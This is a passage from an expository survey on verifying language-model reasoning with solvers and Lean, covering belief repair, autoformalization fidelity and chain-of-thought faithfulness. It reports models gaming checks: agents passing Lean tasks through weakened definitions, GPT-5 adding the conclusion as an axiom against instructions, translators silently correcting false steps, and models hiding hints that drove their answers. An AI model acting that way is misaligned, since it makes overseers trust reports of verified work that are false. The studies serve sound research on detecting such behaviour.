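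Choosing answers this way had little effect on accuracy. On two sets of school science questions, OBQA and QuaRTz, the system got 75.2 and 75.4 per cent right, compared with 75.2 and 74.1 per cent when the network answered directly. Annotators read arguments for 100 correct answers and judged that the conclusion clearly followed in just over 70 per cent of them. The network had also approved the arguments that fell short of this standard. Because the arguments are in English, no kernel can reject a bad inference.

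Entailer does not check for contradictions between beliefs. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the network sometimes affirms contradictory statements, but they did not measure consistency. They examined 51 OBQA questions that the network answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly when it used arguments. A third of these errors came from a false belief and nearly half from bad reasoning. The network can generate premises for almost any claim. An early version produced the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The inference is valid but a premise is false, as in the proof about Pingu.

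Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, combined the two designs in a system called REFLEX. It uses Entailer's network to generate premises for every possible answer, then premises for those premises, and so on, along with the negation of each statement. The resulting "belief graph" averages more than 350 nodes per question. Three kinds of rule connect the statements: premises imply their conclusion, exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true, and one of the multiple-choice options should be true. A MaxSAT solver then finds the repair with the lowest total penalty, as in BeliefBank.

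One question was what happens when someone heats ice. The network believed that heating ice makes it melt, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. But when asked directly whether heating ice leaves a puddle, it answered no. The solver corrected this answer to yes.

The table compares the two systems that used a solver. The BeliefBank row is for the solver without reminders, and its accuracy figures are F1 scores.

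| Test | Consistency before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | 72.5% → 96.0% | 69.3% → 85.8% |
| REFLEX, EntailmentBank | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| REFLEX, OBQA | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| REFLEX, QuaRTz | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

REFLEX made the beliefs much more consistent but hardly more accurate, probably because its rules came from the same network as the beliefs, so the solver had no independent information to correct them. In one case, the network correctly classified as false the statement that river deltas are reservoirs that can always provide fresh water. But it assigned high confidence to the statements that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to a wrong one.

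Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. False beliefs contributed to about 30 per cent of the errors, and missing rules to another 30 per cent. In about 10 per cent, the network had accepted a bad rule, for example that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and a spider is an animal. A kernel would reject that inference but accept the one about river deltas.

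### Reflective equilibrium

BeliefBank and REFLEX change the stored beliefs but not the network, so the network can make the same mistakes the next time someone asks. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) instead trains a network on the consequences of its own beliefs. The method is based on reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases, a few at a time, until they fit together.

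Betz and Richardson also suggest a reason why networks contradict themselves. Suppose three authors rank Anna, Ben and Carla by height:

- The first author's order, from tallest to shortest, is Anna, Ben, Carla.
- The second author's order is Ben, Carla, Anna.
- The third author's order is Carla, Anna, Ben.

Suppose three authors write about the heights of Anna, Ben and Carla. Two of them think Anna is taller than Ben, two think Ben is taller than Carla, and two think Carla is taller than Anna. Each author is consistent, but the three majority opinions cannot all be true. A network that learns how often its training texts assert each claim can therefore contradict itself even if each text is consistent. One language model placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

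The majority opinions are consistent if they are treated as credences. Someone who thought each author equally likely to be right would give each of the three claims a credence of two thirds. The contradiction appears only when the network turns each credence into a plain yes. This is a good reason for a formal belief system to keep its credences, even when people mostly ask it for plain answers.

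To test their explanation, Betz and Richardson trained 120 networks from scratch on texts by simulated authors, who used an artificial language to write about the order of 200 objects. They measured a network's credence in a sentence by hiding the relation between its two objects and reading off the probability the network gave each possible relation. These credences roughly matched the share of authors who held each view, as long as most authors had expressed a view.

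The researchers then trained each network on its own writing for 600 steps. At each step, they prompted the network with sentences it strongly believed, and it continued the text. The simulated authors had often written two claims followed by their consequence, so the network did too. It gave some of these consequences a low credence, and training on them raised that credence. In one group of networks, the share of contradictory triples like the one about Anna, Ben and Carla fell from about 15 per cent to less than 4 per cent. Further training on the simulated authors' texts gave no comparable improvement.

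Their measure is stricter than the laws of probability. It counts a credence of two thirds in each of the three claims as a violation, so part of the 15 per cent may have been disagreement among the authors that the network represented correctly. The simulated world also had no true order of the objects, so the experiment could not test whether the networks' beliefs became more accurate. Betz and Richardson leave open whether the method works on natural language.

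*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) introduced a version of reflective equilibrium, with algorithms for large language models, and linked it to greater accuracy and truthfulness in theory and in experiments. This link must depend on the network's initial beliefs, because a network could also reach equilibrium while believing that all birds, including penguins, can fly.

### Leaving the inference to a solver

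Some benchmarks avoid the problem of false premises by supplying the premises and asking only what follows from them. *Logic-LM* (2023) divided this task into three stages. A language model translates the problem into a symbolic language, a solver works out an answer that is correct as long as the translation is, and a language model or a simple program translates the answer back into ordinary language.

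*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar design with Prover9, an automatic prover for first-order logic. The language model translates each problem ten times, Prover9 returns "true", "false" or "uncertain" for each translation, and the most common verdict becomes the answer. *LINC* compared this method with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in English.

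On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated puzzles with many simple rules, GPT-4 with Prover9 got 98.3 per cent right, 26 percentage points more than with chain of thought. The advantage was largest for puzzles that need many steps, because Prover9 does not make mistakes in long derivations. On FOLIO, which has problems written by experts in more natural English, GPT-4 got 72.5 per cent right with Prover9 and 75.3 per cent with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prover9 raised the scores of weaker models on both benchmarks.

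The two methods made different kinds of mistake on FOLIO. With chain of thought, GPT-4 sometimes applied a rule in reverse. From "students with an F1 visa need to apply for work permission" and "Mike needs to apply for work permission", it concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. With Prover9, the main cause of mistakes was information missing from the translation. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read the book *Walden*. The translation did not include the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not derive that he gained knowledge, and it returned "uncertain".

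Missing information usually leads to "uncertain" rather than a wrong verdict. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60 per cent of the problems whose answer was "true" or "false", compared with 75 per cent for chain of thought.

These comparisons used models from 2023, so they do not show how much a solver would help a current reasoning model. Olausson and colleagues also found errors in 22 of the 204 problems they planned to use from the FOLIO benchmark, and *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) has since provided verified annotations.

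Recent work concentrates on translating English into logical formulas. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports that this is still difficult for small models, and trains them to list the predicates, such as "is a person", before writing the formulas. A checking program can then catch predicates with the wrong number of arguments, which was the most common syntax error in LINC. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, use conventional grammar software to derive possible readings of each English sentence, and accept a network's formula if a solver proves it equivalent to one of them. The system abstains if the check is inconclusive, and they report nearly perfect accuracy on the rest. However, even an exact translation is false if the original sentence is false, as "all birds fly" is.

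### Making hidden premises explicit

Outside benchmarks, the question rarely includes every premise that the answer needs. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check a language model's step-by-step reasoning by adding the missing premises and stating where each one comes from. One of their examples asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The system works as follows:

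1. A language model translates a step of the reasoning, such as "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", into logic.
2. The solver Z3 checks whether the step follows from what the system has already accepted, or contradicts it.
3. If neither is the case, the language model proposes premises from the question, from a source document, or from common sense. Here it proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
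4. Z3 checks that the new premises are consistent with what the system has accepted and that the step now follows.

The final step also needs the source document's rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies. If every step passes, the system returns the reasoning with a list of its premises. Otherwise, it reports which steps it could not translate, which contradict earlier statements, and which are "ungrounded", meaning it found no suitable premises for them.

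The last two are easy to confuse. The premise about age implies only that Charlie is at most 18, which leaves open whether he is at most 15, so the step "Charlie is at most 15" would be ungrounded. Feng and colleagues write instead that it would contradict the premise.

They tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter, on tax-law questions from a benchmark called SARA, and on biomedical questions from BioASQ. The last column of the table follows from the other figures they report:

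| Benchmark | Reasoning that passed | Right answers when it passed | Right answers when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Passing the check was strong evidence that an answer was right on the ProofWriter puzzles, but almost no evidence on the biomedical questions in BioASQ. When the model revised its reasoning in response to the reported errors, the share that passed rose to 60.1 per cent on ProofWriter, 25.2 per cent on SARA and 33.4 per cent on BioASQ, but the share of right answers changed by no more than about two percentage points.

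The researchers also used the check to choose training data for a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Training on reasoning that passed the check raised the model's accuracy on ProofWriter from 47.5 to 51.1 per cent, while training on randomly chosen reasoning from the same source left it at 47.3 per cent. On BioASQ, accuracy was 79.7 per cent after training on reasoning that passed and 78.5 per cent after training on the random selection.

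Nearly all the reasoning that passed depended on premises the language model had added. Without them, only 3.3 per cent passed on ProofWriter, 2.9 per cent on BioASQ and 0.6 per cent on SARA. This is a weakness because a model that is allowed to choose its own premises can make almost any step follow, if necessary by adding the step itself as a premise. Z3 would reject the added premise only if it contradicted something the system had already accepted.

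The method therefore needs a person or program to judge the premises. Feng and colleagues used a language model, which approved 87 to 96 per cent of the premises attributed to the question or a document, and 84 to 93 per cent of those attributed to common sense. They acknowledge that the system cannot guarantee true premises, and could list "the sky is purple" as a premise if the reasoning required it.

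### What can justify a premise

A network can avoid asserting doubtful premises by including them in its claim as conditions. For example, "If all birds fly and Pingu is a bird, then Pingu flies" is true, and the kernel can check all of it. However, someone who wants to know whether Pingu flies still needs a reason to accept the two conditions.

Citing a document is the easiest way to support a premise, because a program can check that a quoted sentence appears in the source. The same check cannot show that the sentence is true or that the formal premise has the same meaning. For example, "birds fly" in a children's book may not mean that every bird flies, but `h1` allows no exceptions. Citations work best for rules that the document itself creates. A tax law partly determines who qualifies for a benefit, while a biology textbook only reports what its authors believe about birds.

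Observation can support premises about particular things. For example, a camera and an image classifier could support the premise that Pingu is a bird, but any proof that uses this premise would then depend on the camera working and the classifier being right. Observing flying birds can't prove that all birds fly, however many are observed, but one reliable observation of a flightless bird disproves it.

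A person can also accept or reject the premises. Tafjord and colleagues imagine a conversation in which Entailer outputs the claim that a magnet attracts a penny, with the premises that pennies are made of copper and that copper is magnetic. The user replies that copper is not magnetic, and the system stores the correction for later questions. In a small test of this idea with BeliefBank, a person corrected about six false beliefs after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each two percentage points higher, not counting the corrected beliefs.

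People who accept the same premises must accept whatever validly follows from them, so a proof can at least narrow their disagreement to the premises, even though accepting a premise doesn't make it true. But reviewing premises takes time. A full check of REFLEX's beliefs would require reading hundreds of statements for every question, which nobody would do.

A credence lets the system use an uncertain premise. "All birds fly" should have a credence of almost 0, since ostriches and penguins don't fly. But a system that has been told only that Pingu is a bird could reasonably give 0.95 to "if Pingu is a bird, Pingu flies". If it also gives 0.99 to "Pingu is a bird", its credence in the conclusion has to be at least 0.94. Once it is told that Pingu is a penguin, its credence in the first premise should fall to nearly 0. The proof is still valid, so the kernel's check cannot show that this credence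 should change.

The system also needs credences, which Entailer and REFLEX take from the network's own scores. In REFLEX, these scores tended to be so close to 0 or 1 that the researchers had to rescale them. Comparing scores with known answers can show how often statements with a score of 0.9 are true, but only on average and only for statements similar to those tested. A false statement can still have a high score, as the network's false beliefs about river deltas did.

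## Tests of whether the formal statement says what was meant

The Lean version of a true English premise can mean something different, and no kernel can detect this. A wrong translation is most harmful when it makes a false claim provable, for example by adding an impossible premise or weakening a definition.

### Two false claims with valid proofs

Suppose someone claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. This is false, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45. But the following Lean version has a valid proof:

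```lean
theorem power_step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  rcases x with _ | _ | n
  · simp at h
  · simp at h
  · rw [pow_succ, pow_succ] at h
    omega
```

The person meant *x* to be a real number, about 1.46, but `x : ℕ` makes it a whole number. The whole-number powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5, so the premise `h` is impossible and any conclusion follows from it. The proof derives a contradiction in each of three cases: *x* is 0, *x* is 1, or *x* is larger. The example is modelled on a real error that *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) reports in Kimina-Autoformalizer, a small model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. When the claim had the correct number, 45, the same model made *x* a real number.

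The error can also be in a definition:

```lean
def Composite (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ a b, a * b = n

theorem composite_97 : Composite 97 := ⟨1, 97, rfl⟩
```

This is the earlier mistake of leaving out "both greater than 1", but here it is in the definition, so someone who reads only the theorem will see nothing wrong. The axiom list does not reveal the mistake either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains that a shortcut in a definition changes what the statement says, not how the proof works. It cites a 2026 research swarm, a large group of AI agents working together, in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of such a shortcut rather than a real proof. One case cannot establish how common this is, but counting compiled proofs would have made the swarm's achievements look roughly twice as large.

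Even a low rate of such errors matters. In the earlier example of 100 guesses, the prover proved 54 of the 60 right answers and none of the 40 wrong ones. Suppose the translator turns 5 per cent of the wrong answers into provable statements. The prover then proves 2 wrong answers, so 2 of the 56 accepted answers are wrong, or 3.6 per cent. If the questions were so hard that the prover could prove only 6 of the right answers, 2 of the 8 accepted answers would be wrong, or 25 per cent. Accepted answers are therefore less trustworthy on hard questions, even if the translator makes no more mistakes there.

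### How often a translation that compiles is wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. There was no answer key, because the textbooks contain no Lean code and a statement can have several correct translations. The researchers instead accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for having the same meaning as the original.

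The most successful of the eight systems was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could look things up in Mathlib, request a draft from a specialized translator, and revise its work using Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but both judges accepted only 131 of them. Three people reviewed the other 67 blind, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong. So at least 27 per cent of the translations that compiled did not match the meaning of the textbook statements.

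One of these statements is about a set of matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The textbook concludes that the set contains the identity matrix, which is correct if every matrix in the set has an inverse. The agent left out that condition. Every function in Lean must return a value, and Mathlib's inverse function returns the zero matrix when a matrix has no inverse. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. One of the two judges and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

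This error turns a true theorem into a false statement, so a prover would waste time on it but would not give the system a false belief. The errors in `power_step` and `Composite` are more dangerous because they would give the system a false belief. Zhang and colleagues did not have the statements proved, so their figures do not show how many errors were of this more dangerous kind.

Lean's error messages were the main source of wrong translations that compiled. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 access to the messages and no other tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. Of these, the number the judges accepted rose from 45 to 127, and the number they rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps revising until its translation compiles can get there by changing the meaning of the statement. Among agents with access to the messages, the judges accepted 82.9 per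 cent of the translations that took one or two steps and only 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, but among agents that had tools without the error messages, acceptance fell only from 34.5 to 18.9 per cent.

These results depend on the judges, so Zhang and colleagues compared the judges with people on 59 translations by Aristotle, which was not one of the eight systems. The judges' verdict matched the majority of three reviewers in 54 cases. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in only 76 to 91 per cent of cases, so a higher score would not have meant much.

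### When the judge makes more mistakes than the translator

The researchers then gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt at each statement and no tools. About 95 per cent of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83 per cent of the statements for each model, compared with 21 per cent when it judged its own single attempts.

That left 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine each one, using Lean to test the reasons for and against it, and had GPT-6.1 Sol check the result. They found only four real translation errors. In one, the formal statement should have counted the different commutative groups with *n* elements, but Lean filled in the same default multiplication for all of them. The statement therefore means that there is only one such group for every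 *n*, although there are two for *n* = 4.

The review attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by the judge, false or unclear textbook statements, or both. GPT-5.2 had given two nearly identical translations grades of 10 and 2. For nine pairs of translations with different grades, Lean proved that the two statements were equivalent, so the difference in grades is hard to defend even if the reviewing models are unreliable.

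The newer models probably make far fewer errors, but four is likely an underestimate. Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and in an earlier comparison the same procedure missed about one in six of the errors that people found. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also freely available online, so the models may have seen them in training.

A simple formula explains why a judge's rejections mean less as translators improve. Let *e* be the share of translations that are wrong, *f* the share of correct translations that the judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

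*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

If a test rejects 10 per cent of correct translations and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones, the share of its rejections that are real errors depends on how many translations are wrong. That share is 79 per cent when 30 per cent of the translations are wrong, but 8 per cent when only 1 per cent are.

Such a judge can still be worth using for a system that can keep the rejected answers with a lower credence. With 1,000 guesses instead of 100, the prover would prove 540 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The judge would reject 54 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, so three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. But the share of wrong answers would fall from 3.6 per cent (20 of 560) before judging to about 0.4 per cent (2 of 488) among the answers it accepted.

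### Whether models mistranslate on purpose

Random mistakes are less worrying than mistakes that make the proof easier. A network that writes both the formal statement and the proof could translate a premise so that it already contains the conclusion. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. They count a translation error as gaming if it allows a proof that an accurate translation would not, whatever the model intended.

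They used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar benchmark. The models had to invent their own predicates and write the premises as axioms, so no library limited what they could write. There were four conditions, and the researchers ran each three times:

- **Free answer:** the model translated the problem, decided whether the conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and wrote the proof, all at once.
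- **Assigned answer:** the model had to prove that the conclusion was true and, in a separate run, that it was false. It could report failure.
- **Assigned answer with a hint:** the prompt added that a literal translation might not be enough, and no longer included an example of a model reporting failure.
- **Two stages:** the model first translated the problem. In a second stage it received the translation and had to write a proof without changing it.

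The models rarely forced a proof in the first three conditions. When free to choose, they answered "uncertain" in 27 to 43 per cent of cases, and their "true" and "false" answers were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. When the answer was assigned, an accurate translation should have allowed a proof in at most one direction. The models proved both directions for a few problems, but on FOLIO most of these problems already had contradictory premises.

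A language model then classified 124 wrong answers from these conditions and found an accurate translation in 95 of them. The hint may have had some effect, because 35 per cent of the wrong answers with it had a bad translation, compared with 16 per cent without it, but these are only 17 and 12 cases.

Separating translation from proof did not solve the problem. In the second stage, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs, despite an instruction not to change any. In more than half of these cases, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added an axiom in only some runs, those runs had taken more attempts, so it seems to have added axioms mostly after failing to find a proof without them. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation in the second stage, and its errors came from the first.

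In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. This follows only with a further premise that those Olympics were held in Tokyo. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom, but then answered "uncertain" because it recognized that the axiom was not legitimate. DeepSeek-R1 used the same formula for the premise and the conclusion, although it had noted in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial, and answered "true".

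A program can find GPT-5's axiom by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation is the same in both stages, so this comparison can't find it, and the language model that looked for errors missed it too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other errors may have gone undetected in the same way, so the finding of no systematic gaming applies only to errors that left some trace.

Kim and colleagues also only prompted the two models for proofs and did not train them on the results. Rewarding a model for every proof the kernel accepted would also reward bad translations that pass, so training could teach the model to produce them, much like the provers that learned to restate a question as its answer.

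### Translating steps that are wrong

To check a network's reasoning one step at a time, a system has to translate bad steps as accurately as good ones. If the translator corrects a bad step, the kernel accepts a step that the network never took.

FaithformBench tests for this with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. GPT-5.2 made a false copy of each step by changing as little as possible. Three language models judged 97.8 per cent of the copies false, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed. Eight translators then translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove each formal statement and its negation. If the prover can prove the translation of a false step, the translator has made what Cornish and colleagues call a silent correction. If the prover can refute the translation of a true step, the translator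 has introduced an error.

This method needs no answer key or judge of meaning, because the researchers already know whether the original step is true. All four specialized translators often made silent corrections. Goedel, which translated correct steps most successfully, generally made the most. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialized models learned to do this in training, which rewarded output that led to valid proofs. This would also explain why Kimina-Autoformalizer changed the type of *x* only when the number was wrong.

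The test can miss errors but rarely gives false alarms. The researchers do not count a case as a failure when the prover can prove neither the statement nor its negation. A translator could also change the meaning of a step without changing whether it is true. In the extreme case, it could get a perfect score by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses translations to find the first mistake in a proof written in English. The system first divides the proof into very small steps, because a prover can otherwise skip over a mistake. Suppose a proof reads "*x* = 2, so *x*² = 5, so *x* is even." If Lean checks only that *x* is even when *x* = 2, the check passes and the false middle step goes unnoticed.

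For each suspicious step, the system writes a formal statement, and a language model scores how well the statement matches the step. The score is √(*P* × *C*) × *H*, where *P* is the match between the premises, *C* the match between the conclusions, and *H* an overall rating that covers errors such as a reversed implication. All three are between 0 and 1. If a translation keeps the conclusion but only half of the premises, it scores at most √0.5, or about 0.71. The system rewrites statements that score too low, and ignores what Lean proves about them if they do not improve. It then tries to prove the statement or, if the step looks wrong, to prove its negation or find a counterexample. It does not count a failed proof attempt as evidence for or against the step.

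The researchers tested this on 350 olympiad-style problems with proofs by GPT-4o, in which experts had marked the first error, if there was one:

| Method, all using GPT-5.4 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the proof directly | 72.3% |
| Full system | 81.4% |
| Full system with a relaxed fidelity check | 70.9% |
| Full system without the division into small steps | 60.9% |

With the relaxed check, the system did no better than a language model that did not use Lean, because proofs of the wrong statements cancelled out the benefit of proofs of the right ones.

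Unlike the earlier experiments, *LeanSide* (Guo, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lets the person who wrote the text check whether the translation says what they meant. The system is for university students who do not know Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of handwritten work, and the system translates each step into Lean and then back into English. The student sees this English version next to the original step, marked green if Lean verified it and yellow if not. If a reference such as "it" is ambiguous, the system highlights the word and shows how it was interpreted.

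The students can therefore notice when the system has misunderstood them, and they know better than any judge what they meant. Guo and colleagues studied 23 participants alongside a classroom deployment to find out whether and how students used the feedback to revise their proofs. But students see only the English version, which could sound right when the Lean version is wrong. For example, an English translation of `power_step` that left out the type of *x* would look exactly like the original claim.

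### Where the tests disagree

The five studies look for mismatches in different ways, so each can miss errors that another would find:

| Study | What the system translates | How the test finds a mismatch | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Logic problems | Wrong answers, proofs in both directions, changes between stages | A bad translation that leads to the right answer |
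| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements | Two language models, with human checks | A convention in Mathlib that the judges overlook |
| Cornish and colleagues | True steps and false copies | A prover's verdict on each | A change of meaning that leaves a true step true |
| Wang and colleagues | Suspicious steps in a proof | A language model's score | A changed meaning that the scoring model overlooks |
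| Guo and colleagues | Students' own steps | The student reads the interpretation | An error lost in translating back to English |

Kim and colleagues found that models rarely distort a translation to get a proof, while Cornish and colleagues found that they often do. The difference is probably due mainly to which models were tested. The worst results in FaithformBench came from small models with special training, and the general models did better there too. The models in Kim's experiment could also answer "uncertain" or report failure, while a translator in FaithformBench has to produce a statement or fail the test.

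The choice of test also matters. DeepSeek-R1's translation about the medals would have passed the test in FaithformBench, because the benchmark's answer was "true" and the formal version was provable.

Studies also disagree about how reliably language models judge translations. In *Beyond Compilation*, people confirmed about 96 per cent of the translations that both judges accepted. In Kim's experiment, the judge missed serious changes, including one in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max adores. Textbook mathematics may be easier to judge because most of its terms have established definitions in Mathlib, while the logic problems use predicates that the model invented. If that is the reason, claims about the everyday world will be harder to check than mathematics, since most of them need invented predicates too.

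### What each safeguard catches

The simplest safeguard is to stop the prover from changing the statement it was asked to prove. A person writes a challenge file containing the definitions and the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover submits its solution in a separate file. Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, compiles both files in isolation. It checks that the theorem statement and every definition it depends on are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones. It then rechecks the proof with the kernel. SafeVerify, another tool for Lean, similarly compares a trusted file with a submitted one.

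Comparator would catch all of GPT-5's added axioms and any definition the prover weakened in its own file, but it cannot catch an error in the challenge file. If DeepSeek-R1's translation about the medals were the challenge, a one-line proof would pass. Comparator also relies on the kernel, so a soundness bug there can defeat it.

A proof of equivalence compares two translations of the same text. If a person has already confirmed one of them, the proof shows that the other is right too. If two translators worked independently, it shows that they agree, though they may have made the same mistake. Any two provable statements imply each other, since each can be proved while ignoring the other. BEq, the method Zhang and colleagues used, therefore requires a proof in each direction that uses the statement it starts from. They applied it to 183 pairs of translations that the judges had accepted,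 and it proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 in which the two versions were written differently. It could not settle whether the other 70 were equivalent.

Trying to prove the negation catches translations that have turned a true statement into a false one, such as the one about matrices, where a prover could find a zero matrix as a counterexample. The same test fails on `power_step`, because proving the negation of the whole theorem would require a whole number *x* for which 3ˣ = 5 and 3ˣ⁺² is not 51, and no such number exists. To catch an impossible premise, the system has to keep the premises and try to prove `False` from them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 audit that used mechanical checks to certify hundreds of defects in Lean benchmarks, including statements that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions.

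These checks might not reveal the error in the definition of `Composite`. The statement that 97 is composite is true under that definition, its premises are not contradictory, and a second translator might have made the same omission. A person could find the error by reading the definition or by testing it on a number known to be prime. This takes far less work than reading a proof because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that human reviewers of a formalization of results from kinetic theory noticed that a theorem Lean had accepted was trivial, because a class of functions in it contained only the zero function.

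People also miss errors. In *Beyond Compilation*, a majority of the human judges accepted a translation that omitted the condition *a* ≤ *b*, and a Lean check showed that the statement is false without it. For statements that matter, a reader deciding whether the definitions express the intended meaning should therefore have the results of the mechanical checks, including any counterexamples.

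## Tests of whether the proof gives the real reason for the answer

A network can answer a question correctly, translate it accurately and supply a valid proof, but still have reached the answer some other way, as in the example of 91. Checking the steps of the proof cannot show whether the proof gives the network's reason, because that depends on what caused the answer.

### A causal definition

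A proof is a faithful justification if the network would have answered differently had the proof or its premises been different in a way that matters to the conclusion. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for checklists and other structured justifications. Testing for faithfulness requires changing the justification, or something else that may have caused the answer, and seeing what the network does.

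A true claim usually has many valid proofs, so checking that a proof is valid doesn't show that it gives the real reason for the answer. For example, n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd number n. One proof factors n² − 1 into (n − 1)(n + 1). These factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. Another proof substitutes 2k + 1 for n, which gives 4k(k + 1), and k(k + 1) is always even. *Explorable Proofs* (2026), which links written proofs to Lean code, reports a case in which the written proof factored n² − 1 but the Lean proof substituted 2k + 1.

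A network that asserts the claim may have used neither route. It could have tried 3, 5 and 7, got 8, 24 and 48, and guessed the rest. It could also have remembered the claim from a textbook or copied it from a hint in the question. A prover could then find either proof, and the kernel would accept both. Lean's logic even counts any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance, as Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*

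A proof written before the answer may also be unfaithful, because the network may not use it to produce the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes post hoc reasoning, which a model produces to justify an answer it already has, from reasoning that looks coherent but has no causal connection to the question or the answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence comes from chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes in ordinary language. In a common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C only with the hint, the hint caused the answer, and reasoning that does not mention it has left out a cause.

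Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggested answers and other biasing features shifted models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

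Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints that a model acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. These measurements are rough, because when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

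Which text the user sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its "thinking" text, which many products hide, in 55.4 per cent of cases, and nowhere in 11.8 per cent. The visible answer mentioned the hint in the remaining cases, about a third of the total.

A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have given its real reasons for the answer. The hint may have led it to check an option it would otherwise have skipped, and that check may have determined the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more generally that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

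In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted no hints and asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13 per cent for one production model but was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. These rates are not comparable with the far worse ones from the hint studies, which count only the questions on which a hint worked.

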